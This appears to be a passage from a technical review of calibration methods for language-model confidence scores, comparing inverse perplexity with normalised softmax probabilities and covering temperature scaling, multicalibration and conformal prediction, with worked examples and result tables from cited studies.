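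Most tokens in a code revision are easy to predict, so inverse perplexity is close to 1 whether or not the revision is right. For most models, the scores of right and wrong revisions differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. Separating them on the raw scale takes a very steep slope, and standard logistic regression software penalises steep slopes. This penalty seems to be at least part of the reason the calibrated scores cluster together. On revisions that answered reviewers' comments, inverse perplexity was slightly better than the least likely token's probability at ranking right revisions above wrong ones, yet its calibrated scores still usually fell into three bins or fewer. Converting the scores to log-odds before calibration might help, though Lin and colleagues did not test this. Scores of 0.97 and 0.99 differ by 0.02 on the raw scale but by 1.12 in log-odds.

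### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, *T*, and works on the whole list of option probabilities. It divides every option's logit by *T* and applies the softmax again. Software that has stored only the normalised probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even. People usually choose *T* to maximise the average log-probability of the correct options in the calibration set. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option has the highest probability, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

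However, the order of the questions can change because the new top probability depends on all the options. The table shows two questions at a temperature of 2.

| Option probabilities | Top score before | Top score after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.4898, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.510 | 0.498 |
| 0.72, 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.720 | 0.481 |

The second question has a much higher top probability than the first before scaling, but a lower one afterwards. In the first question, the top two options are almost equally likely, so evening them out changes little, and the other two remain negligible. In the second, all three weaker options gain a substantial share of the probability. This reversal cannot happen with only two options, because the top probability determines the other one. Temperature scaling is then the same as linear scaling on the log-odds with a slope of 1/*T* and an intercept of 0.

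Temperature scaling suits the maximum normalised softmax, which comes with a list of probabilities to rescale. Inverse perplexity is a single number, so developers usually map it directly to a probability with binning or linear scaling. They could also apply a temperature *T* to its log-odds, but without an intercept a raw score of 0.5 would stay at 0.5, even if only 30% of such answers were right. Another option is to divide the logits at every token by *T* and recompute inverse perplexity, which requires the logits of the whole vocabulary at every step.

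*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) applied four calibration methods to the average values of three kinds of confidence signal, including token probabilities. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons and temperature scaling did worst overall, which may be because temperature scaling has no intercept. Isotonic regression was unstable when the calibration set was small.

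### How many labels each method needs

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares the methods on option probabilities from Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and computes one logit for each option. Laya's confidence is a maximum normalised softmax, except that no probability can fall outside the list because Laya doesn't generate text. The 1,065 test questions were synthetic, and a language model supplied the labels.

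The researchers divided the questions into four groups by type and number of options, and fitted each method separately in each group. The ECEs below are averages over the four groups. Before calibration, the average was 0.143.

| Method | Tested on the questions used for fitting | Tested on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.076 |
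| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.074 |

Histogram binning and isotonic regression look perfect on the data they were fitted to, which is why a calibrator needs testing on separate questions.

Temperature scaling needed the fewest labels. When fitted on ten questions per group, it reduced the average ECE to 0.089. Platt scaling needed 20 questions per group to bring the error below 65% of its original value, histogram binning needed 40, and isotonic regression needed 80. Temperature scaling has only one parameter to estimate, and its fitting uses information about which option was right, whereas the other methods use only whether the top option was right. With 40 or more questions per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling.

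### Rescaling without correctness labels

Putting a score on a familiar scale does not calibrate it. Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, convert the perplexity of a summary of old COBOL code into a confidence from 0 to 10. A perplexity of 1.2 or less gets 10, one of 8.5 or more gets 0, and the scale is linear in between. A summary with a perplexity of 2 therefore gets

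$$10 \times \left(1 - \frac{2 - 1.2}{8.5 - 1.2}\right) = 8.9$$

The two limits come from the spread of perplexities in a separate set of summaries, and they don't depend on which of those summaries were right. Colombo and colleagues call them calibrated thresholds, but a score of 8.9 does not mean that 89% of such summaries are correct. If the model got half as many summaries right but its perplexities were unchanged, every score would be the same.

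Rescaling perplexity to a 0 to 10 score instead of turning it into a probability is understandable, since there were no correct summaries to compare with and the aim is to decide which summaries an expert should check first. Rescaling is enough for that if perplexity ranks the summaries well. It also allows perplexity to be averaged with the other 0 to 10 score, which measures agreement between models. To turn the result into a probability, experts would have to judge a sample of the summaries.

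### Errors that cancel out

A score can be well calibrated overall but badly wrong on every subject. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and also supplies academic citations. Suppose it answers 100 questions of each kind and every answer has a score of 0.70. If 95 of the capitals and 45 of the citations are right, then 140 of the 200 answers are right, or 70%. The score is calibrated overall, but it is 25 percentage points too low for capitals and 25 too high for citations. A map from the raw score alone can't fix this, because it gives all answers with the same score the same probability.

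Khan and Misri found a real case in the two largest groups of Laya's questions.

| Options per question | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Best adjustment to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 681 | 68.7% | 63.3% | × 0.75 |
| 11 or more | 270 | 72.2% | 94.7% | × 4.20 |

The ECE over all questions was 0.073, which looks acceptable. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised it to 0.173, because the compromise value flattened the probabilities in the larger group, where confidence was already too low. Fitting a separate temperature to each group reduced the overall ECE to 0.039.

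Small groups can also look miscalibrated by chance. One of Laya's groups had only 25 questions and an ECE of 0.154. In simulations, a perfectly calibrated score had an ECE of up to about 0.20 on groups that small, so the observed error is not evidence of miscalibration.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated within each of many groups of questions. For every group *g* and every score *p*,

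$$P(Y = 1 \mid s = p,\; x \in g) = p$$

The groups may overlap. A question can be about mathematics and also require school-level knowledge, and the score should be right on average for both groups.

Detommaso and colleagues form groups in two ways. The first is to cluster questions with similar meanings, also taking the raw score into account. To compare meanings, a separate model converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for questions with similar meanings. The second is to ask the language model about each question, for example whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. The resulting groups are easier for people to understand, but they require extra runs of the model for every new question, and the model may classify some questions wrongly.

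If the groups didn't overlap, one could simply run histogram binning in each. Lin, Liu and colleagues do something similar with Platt scaling, fitting a separate curve to each cluster of code revisions. This improved on a single shared curve, particularly for revisions that answered reviewers' comments. With overlapping groups, correcting one group changes the scores in others, so the basic algorithm works by repeated patching:

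1. Choose a tolerance α and round every score to a grid with steps of about α.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, find the gap between the accuracy and the score. Square it and multiply by the share of all answers that the combination contains.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and move its scores to its accuracy, rounding to the grid.
4. Repeat until, for every group, the average squared gap times the group's share of all answers is no more than α.

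The invented example below has 400 answers, all with a raw score of 0.70, and two overlapping groups: questions about mathematics and long questions. The tolerance is 0.005.

| Kind of question | Right, out of 100 | Raw score | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, long | 30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, short | 60 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
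| Other, long | 70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Other, short | 70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The mathematics group has the largest error at first. Its accuracy is 45%, so patch 1 lowers all its scores to 0.45. Only 30% of the long questions with a score of 0.45 are answered correctly, so patch 2 lowers their scores. The only mathematics questions that still have a score of 0.45 are the short ones. These are answered correctly 60% of the time, so patch 3 raises their scores.

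Apart from rounding, each patch lowers the Brier score by the amount computed in step 2. The Brier score can't fall below 0, so the process must end. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² patches, after which the average squared calibration error in each group is less than α divided by the group's share of all answers. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for small groups. With α = 0.005, the limit on the error is 0.01 for a group with half of all the answers, which corresponds to a typical gap of up to 0.1. For a group with 1% of the answers, the limit is 0.5, a gap of about 0.7, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

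### Overfitting and simpler corrections

The patches can also fit noise. A combination of one group and one score may contain only eight calibration-set answers. If three are right, the algorithm moves the score to about 0.38, although the standard error is 0.17. Detommaso and colleagues make three changes to reduce this problem:

- **Larger sets.** Each patch covers all the answers in a group with scores at or below *p*, or all those at or above *p*, instead of only those at exactly *p*. If the average error is zero below every possible cut-off, it must also be zero in the thin slice between any two cut-offs, so the goal stays the same.
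- **Linear patches.** These larger sets contain a range of scores, so each patch uses linear scaling on the log-odds instead of moving every score to the same value.
- **Early stopping.** The algorithm stops when the Brier score on separate labelled answers no longer improves, or when the next set to patch is too small.

Most of the improvement came from the larger sets. Linear patches without the larger sets usually did worse than the original algorithm, because scores within one narrow bin are nearly identical and give little evidence about a slope.

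A simpler alternative fits one logistic regression to the raw score and the group memberships. The regression makes the mean score equal the accuracy in each group, which is enough to correct the scores in the example of state capitals and citations. It doesn't guarantee calibration at each score within a group, so a group's high scores could still be too high and its low scores too low.

The choice of groups matters as much as the algorithm. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found errors that cancelled out within a single subject. On computer security questions with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% on the questions where the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% on the rest.

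They therefore added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises a claim or checks a step. Another language model identified these features. The table gives Brier scores for Qwen3-8B's answers to new questions.

| Calibration method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
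| Subject groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four sets, the reasoning groups did nearly as well alone as with the subject groups, but on PopQA the subject groups mattered more. Groups can improve the ranking of answers because they add information that the raw score lacks. This makes them promising for reasoning models, whose final answers often all have token probabilities near 1.

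Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding groups can lower the Brier score only if the new groups expose errors that the existing groups do not. Answers that belong to no group never get a patch, so it makes sense to include one group that contains every answer.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction uses the option probabilities to return a set of options instead of a single confidence score. The user picks an error rate, such as 10%, and the sets then contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A common version works as follows:

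1. For each question in the calibration set, compute 1 minus the normalised probability of the correct option. A high value means that the model found the right answer unlikely.
2. Sort these values. With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every option whose value is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Option probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 give a set of two options, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a set of one.

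The guarantee follows from ranking the values of all 100 questions, including the new one. If the questions all come from the same source, in no particular order, the new question's value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer.

The argument holds even if the probabilities are uncalibrated or not sensible, but poor probabilities make the sets larger. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested several versions on four-option MMLU questions, using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave to the letters. One version, "least ambiguous sets", keeps every option above a fixed probability. Its sets contained the right answer 95% of the time, but they had 2.4 options on average, and 68% had more than one.

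*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way to build the sets, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely option downwards and keeps options while the total stays below a fitted threshold. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) describes a method that asks the model the question again with only the options in the set. The model then has fewer wrong options to choose from, but if the set has missed the right answer, the second question has no correct option.

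The guarantee is an average over all questions. If nine tenths of the questions were about history and the rest about law, sets with 90% coverage overall could have 94% coverage on history and 54% on law.

### Questions unlike the calibration set

In that example, if users start asking about law half of the time, coverage falls to 74%, the average of 94% and 54%. The argument about ranks no longer applies, because the new question doesn't come from the same source as the calibration set. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* by calibrating on one subject and testing on another.

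Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) address this in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* by giving more weight to calibration-set questions that resemble the new ones. They convert all the questions to embeddings, train a classifier to tell old questions from new, and use its output to estimate how much more common each kind of question has become. In the example, law has gone from 10% of questions to 50%, so each law question in the calibration set should count five times as much as before, and each history question about 0.56 times as much. The threshold then rises until the prediction sets reach 90% coverage on the new mix.

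The method needs no labels for the new questions, but the calibration set must contain enough similar questions, and the model must be as reliable on each kind of question as it was before. The weights are estimates, so the coverage is only approximately right. On MMLU, the method gave more reliable coverage than standard conformal prediction.

The other calibration methods depend on the calibration set in the same way. In an early experiment, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) fitted a temperature on some multiple-choice datasets and tested it on others. The fitted temperature was 1.35, but the best value for the test questions was 1.13. For a four-option question with a top probability of 0.90 and the rest split equally, a temperature of 1.35 lowers the top probability to 0.79, while 1.13 lowers it to 0.86. The model was overconfident at high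 scores before calibration and underconfident afterwards.

Khan and Misri saw a similar loss when they fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested them on the seventh. The average group ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they split the questions at random. Calibration reduced the error for 31 of 33 versions of the model with random splits, but for only 21 when the test questions came from a set not used for fitting. A random split therefore tends to overstate how well a calibrator will work on new kinds of question.

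With multicalibration, a score that is calibrated within several non-overlapping groups stays calibrated when the groups become more or less common, as long as nothing changes within them. Multicalibration gives no such protection on subjects that the groups do not cover. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their guarantees do not hold for questions deliberately written to mislead the model. Fedorova and colleagues expect groups based on features of the reasoning to transfer better than groups based on subject, since signs of doubt may mean much the same thing in any subject. In their tests, calibrators that used reasoning groups transferred well to other question sets, though each worked best on the set used to fit it.

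A calibrator can also become outdated when the questions stay the same but the prompt, sampling temperature, tokenizer or model version changes. After any such change, the safest course is to check the calibrator on a fresh sample of labelled answers and refit it if necessary.

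## What happens when both scores are applied to the same questions?

Detommaso and colleagues ran both scores on the same six question sets and give the results in their appendices. The normalised softmax had the lower (better) Brier score on four sets before calibration and five after. But each score was evaluated on the answers chosen using that score, which makes the comparison much weaker than it looks.

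The four models were StableBeluga-13B, Mistral-7B, Bloomz-7b1 and Flan-T5-base, all small open models from 2022 and 2023. Five of the question sets came with options labelled right or wrong. TriviaQA did not, so the researchers had each model write four answers to every question and used those as the options. They fitted the calibration methods on a random 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%.

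The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models. "Calibrated" means after IGLB, their multicalibration method with all three changes against overfitting.

| Question set | Softmax, raw | Inverse perplexity, raw | Softmax, calibrated | Inverse perplexity, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.289 | 0.351 | 0.238 | 0.244 |
| MMLU | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.218 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.220 | 0.351 | 0.199 | 0.223 |
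| TruthfulQA | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.206 | 0.186 |
| MathQA | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.173 | 0.199 |
| TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.229 | 0.178 | 0.186 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 produces a Brier score of 0.25. Five of the twelve raw Brier scores are worse than 0.25, and all the calibrated ones are better. Calibration also shrank the largest gap between the two confidence scores, on OpenBookQA, from 0.130 to 0.024, so most of that gap came from badly scaled numbers.

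The softmax led on the same five sets with plain histogram binning, linear scaling or a logistic regression on groups. Only the original multicalibration algorithm, which overfits, put inverse perplexity ahead on TriviaQA as well. Which score leads therefore depends little on the calibrator, but it may depend more on the models tested. On TriviaQA, the gap between the two scores after calibration is less than 0.01, while the standard deviation across models is about 0.04 for each score. The paper gives only averages, so the softmax may not have led for every model.

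### Each score picks its own answer

For each question, Detommaso and colleagues took the option with the highest score as the answer and used that score as the confidence. The two scores can therefore lead to different answers. For example, if the question is about the capital of Australia, Canberra might have the highest softmax and Sydney the highest inverse perplexity. The softmax would then be compared with a label of 1 (correct) and the inverse perplexity with a label of 0 (incorrect).

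The Brier score can make a worse confidence score look better when each confidence score chooses its own answers. Suppose two confidence scores are calibrated, but each gives the same number to every answer, so neither helps find errors. If a fraction *q* of the chosen answers is correct, the Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. A confidence score that picks the right option half the time gets 0.25. One that picks it 20% of the time gets 0.16, which looks much better, although it chooses worse answers and is no better at finding errors.

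*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares scoring each option's text with scoring its label, and finds that accuracy on the same items depends on the method. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) suggests a reason: listing the options in the prompt lets the model compare them, whereas scoring each option's text separately does not. The formula for inverse perplexity suggests that its prompt left out the list. If so, some of the softmax's lead may come from the prompt.

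Detommaso and colleagues do not report how often the chosen answers were right. The "accuracy" column in their tables instead measures how often a score of at least 0.5 went with a right answer or a lower score went with a wrong one. A model that is wrong on 90% of questions and whose answers always score below 0.5 would therefore have an accuracy of 90%.

### Supplied options are not the model's own answers

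Inverse perplexity is mostly useful for answers that a model writes freely, but five of the six sets tested it on options written by someone else. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the score can depend on who wrote the answer. They asked five chat models questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU without showing any options. Under the prompt used to generate the answers, the models' own answers had a mean inverse perplexity of 0.732, and the datasets' reference answers had a mean of 0.273.

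Greedy decoding explains much of this difference, because it picks tokens that are probable in that context. Kim and Kang warn that a threshold set on a model's own answers does not carry over to answers from other sources.

The supplied reference answer's mean score differed more between questions the model got right and wrong than the mean score of the model's own answer did. The reference averaged 0.460 when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong, while the model's own answer averaged 0.833 and 0.658. Part of the larger difference arises because a right answer is often the same string as the reference. The reference's score also can't be used as a confidence score in practice, because the reference comes from the answer key.

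TriviaQA is the part of Detommaso's experiment closest to ordinary use of inverse perplexity, because the models wrote the options themselves. It fits the softmax less well, because two of the four options may state the same fact in different words, or all four may be wrong. Even so, after calibration the softmax had a slightly better Brier score than inverse perplexity on TriviaQA.

### How much better than a constant?

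A calibrated score helps find errors only if it beats a constant score equal to the base rate, which is the overall share of right answers. The paper does not report base rates, but its accuracy column limits what they could have been.

Call that accuracy *A*. If a score is calibrated, treating answers above 0.5 as right and the rest as wrong succeeds at least as often as always guessing the more common outcome. So the larger of *q* and 1 − *q* can be at most *A*, and therefore

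$$q(1-q) \ge A(1-A)$$

The right-hand side is the lowest Brier score possible with a constant. The table applies this to the IGLB results and subtracts the variance of *A* across the four models, because the average of *A*(1 − *A*) is lower than its value at the average *A*. These limits are inferences from the published averages and are approximate because calibration is never exact on test questions.

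| Question set | Softmax, calibrated | Constant for its answers, at least | Inverse perplexity, calibrated | Constant for its answers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.247 |
| MMLU | 0.207 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.223 | 0.221 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.186 | 0.187 |
| MathQA | 0.173 | 0.174 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.185 | 0.186 | 0.197 |

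The constant could have done worse than these limits, up to 0.25, so a score's benefit may be larger than the table shows. On MMLU, for example, the softmax beat a constant by between 0.010 and 0.043. On OpenBookQA, the limit is too loose to show whether inverse perplexity beat a constant.

For the softmax on MathQA, the limit is probably almost exact. IGLB, histogram binning and logistic regression all had an accuracy of 0.776, identical to four decimal places, as we would expect if nearly every calibrated score fell on the same side of 0.5. The accuracy then equals the share of the more common outcome, and giving every answer the same constant score would get 0.776 × 0.224 = 0.174. The calibrated softmax got 0.173, so it was hardly more informative than a constant.

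An accuracy of 0.776 is consistent with a model that answers either 77.6% or 22.4% of questions correctly. The lower figure is much more likely, because MathQA has five options per question and these small models were probably close to guessing.

Inverse perplexity had an accuracy of 0.719 on MathQA, so by the same reasoning its answers were right at least 28% of the time. If the softmax's answers were right only 22% of the time, inverse perplexity led to better answers, and the softmax's better Brier score on MathQA would be due to its lower base rate of correct answers.

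### Possible reasons for the TruthfulQA exception

TruthfulQA may show the same problem in reverse. For inverse perplexity, three calibrators had an accuracy of 0.7453, which suggests that its answers were right about 25% or 75% of the time. The lower figure seems more likely because the questions are built around misconceptions, and a familiar falsehood is often the most probable text. The softmax's answers were right between 32% and 68% of the time. If so, inverse perplexity had the better Brier score because its answers were so consistently wrong. Its calibrated score beat a constant prediction by only about 0.002, while the softmax beat its own constant by at least 0.006.

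A second hypothesis is that raw inverse perplexity has an advantage when most chosen answers are wrong because it can give very low scores. The maximum normalised softmax cannot fall below 1/*K* for *K* options. Calibration can map a high raw score to a low probability, so this hypothesis would not explain the gap that remained after calibration.

The gap may also be partly due to chance. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a 20% test set has about 163. A Brier score measured on that many questions has a standard error of roughly 0.015, and the calibrated gap was 0.020. If all four models answered the same questions, averaging over them reduces this error less than it would if each had answered different ones.

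Publishing the share of right answers for each score and model would be enough to test the first hypothesis. A cleaner experiment would compute both scores on the same answer to each question.

### Letters and free text in later studies

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) has the closest design among later studies. It compares the maximum softmax probability on ordinary MMLU questions with perplexity on an open-ended version of MMLU. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability often improved as models became more capable. Perplexity generally did not predict correctness, and its AUROC did not improve in the same way.

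This favours the softmax more clearly than Detommaso's experiment does, because a lopsided base rate does not raise a score's AUROC. But the answers and the task still differ between the two versions. Removing the options can make a question harder or meaningless. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) dropped 78 of 1,000 questions from one benchmark and 23 of 995 from another for this reason.

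The prompt may also explain some of perplexity's poor results. Kim and Kang kept each free-text answer and its label fixed and changed only the text before the answer. Replacing a bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer raised mean inverse perplexity from 0.149 to 0.732 and its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC rose for all five models on all four question sets. Most of the improvement came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess, perhaps because it stops the model from spreading probability over longer replies.

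An experiment that computes inverse perplexity after a bare question can make a fairly good score look almost useless. Changing the prompt altered the ECE by 0.287 on average.

Kim and Kang also ran SciQ and MMLU with lettered options. The same kind of change altered the ECE of the letter's probability by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU for Qwen3.5-9B. Calibration seems less sensitive to the prompt with lettered options, though the comparison is a little unfair because even the simplest lettered prompt told the model to give only a letter.

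The two scores can also be compared on identical answers when each answer is a single letter, because the answer's inverse perplexity is then the raw label probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both this probability and the normalised version, which divides it by the option mass (the total probability of all the option labels).

That difference can be negligible. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found a mean option mass of 1.000 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions in both languages, so the two versions are practically the same. For Jais, a 7-billion-parameter model adapted for Arabic, the mass was 0.899 in English.

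In Arabic, Jais often replied with an Arabic letter instead of a Latin one. Mariya counted both. Counting only Latin letters lowered the mean option mass from 0.926 to 0.476 and changed the chosen option on 35% of the questions. The overall results were still similar, with accuracy falling from 30.8% to 29.7% and AUROC rising from 0.579 to 0.592.

### Base rates in newer results

Mariya's results also include a newer case similar to MathQA. Fitting a temperature reduced the ECE for Jais on the Arabic questions from 0.308 to 0.042, but 98% of the test questions then had scores in two bins centred between 0.27 and 0.35. Jais answered about 31% of the questions correctly, so the scores were well calibrated mainly because they stayed close to its overall accuracy.

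Qwen's ECE on the English questions was higher after the same treatment, at 0.068, but its scores were more useful. Its AUROC was 0.734, and answering only the 20% of questions with the largest margins reduced the error rate from 44% to 10%.

With perplexity too, calibration can improve while ranking barely changes. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), fitting a map from perplexity to correctness reduced one model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.63 to 0.06, while its AUROC stayed at about 0.74. On PopQA, however, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.30 to 0.61. Perplexity had usually ranked wrong answers above right ones there, and the fitted map apparently reversed much of that order.

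A raw Brier score from a newer model is also hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports 0.215 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU, compared with an average of 0.248 for the raw softmax in Detommaso's experiment. But if a model is right 69% of the time, assigning 69% confidence to every answer would also give a Brier score of about 0.215. Kim and Kang measured an accuracy of 79% for the same model on four MMLU subjects, so its raw confidence may well have scored worse than a constant confidence would have.

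Kissling and colleagues report both accuracy and Brier scores, which makes the check more direct for their uncalibrated softmax over full statements.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score of a constant | Brier score of the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 15.6% | 0.132 | 0.241 |
| OPT 6.7B | 42.8% | 0.245 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% | 0.235 | 0.133 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.9% | 0.248 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.0% | 0.250 | 0.155 |

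The four larger models beat a constant by 0.06 to 0.10, far more than the minimum benefits in Detommaso's experiment. Newer training is probably not the main reason for the difference, since OPT 6.7B dates from 2022. The questions have from a few to 60 options, so some are much easier than others, and a score can beat a constant simply by being lower on questions with many options. The constants are slightly approximate because the accuracies average over several wordings of each statement.

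In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested normalised label probabilities on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one label for almost every question. Müller and colleagues point out that the ECE can still be low if those scores happen to be close to the model's average accuracy.

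Reasoning models differed by developer. The label probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral were as extreme as those of the instruction-tuned models. Those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 remained more spread out and were often calibrated as well as those of their base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but they did not have the details needed to check.
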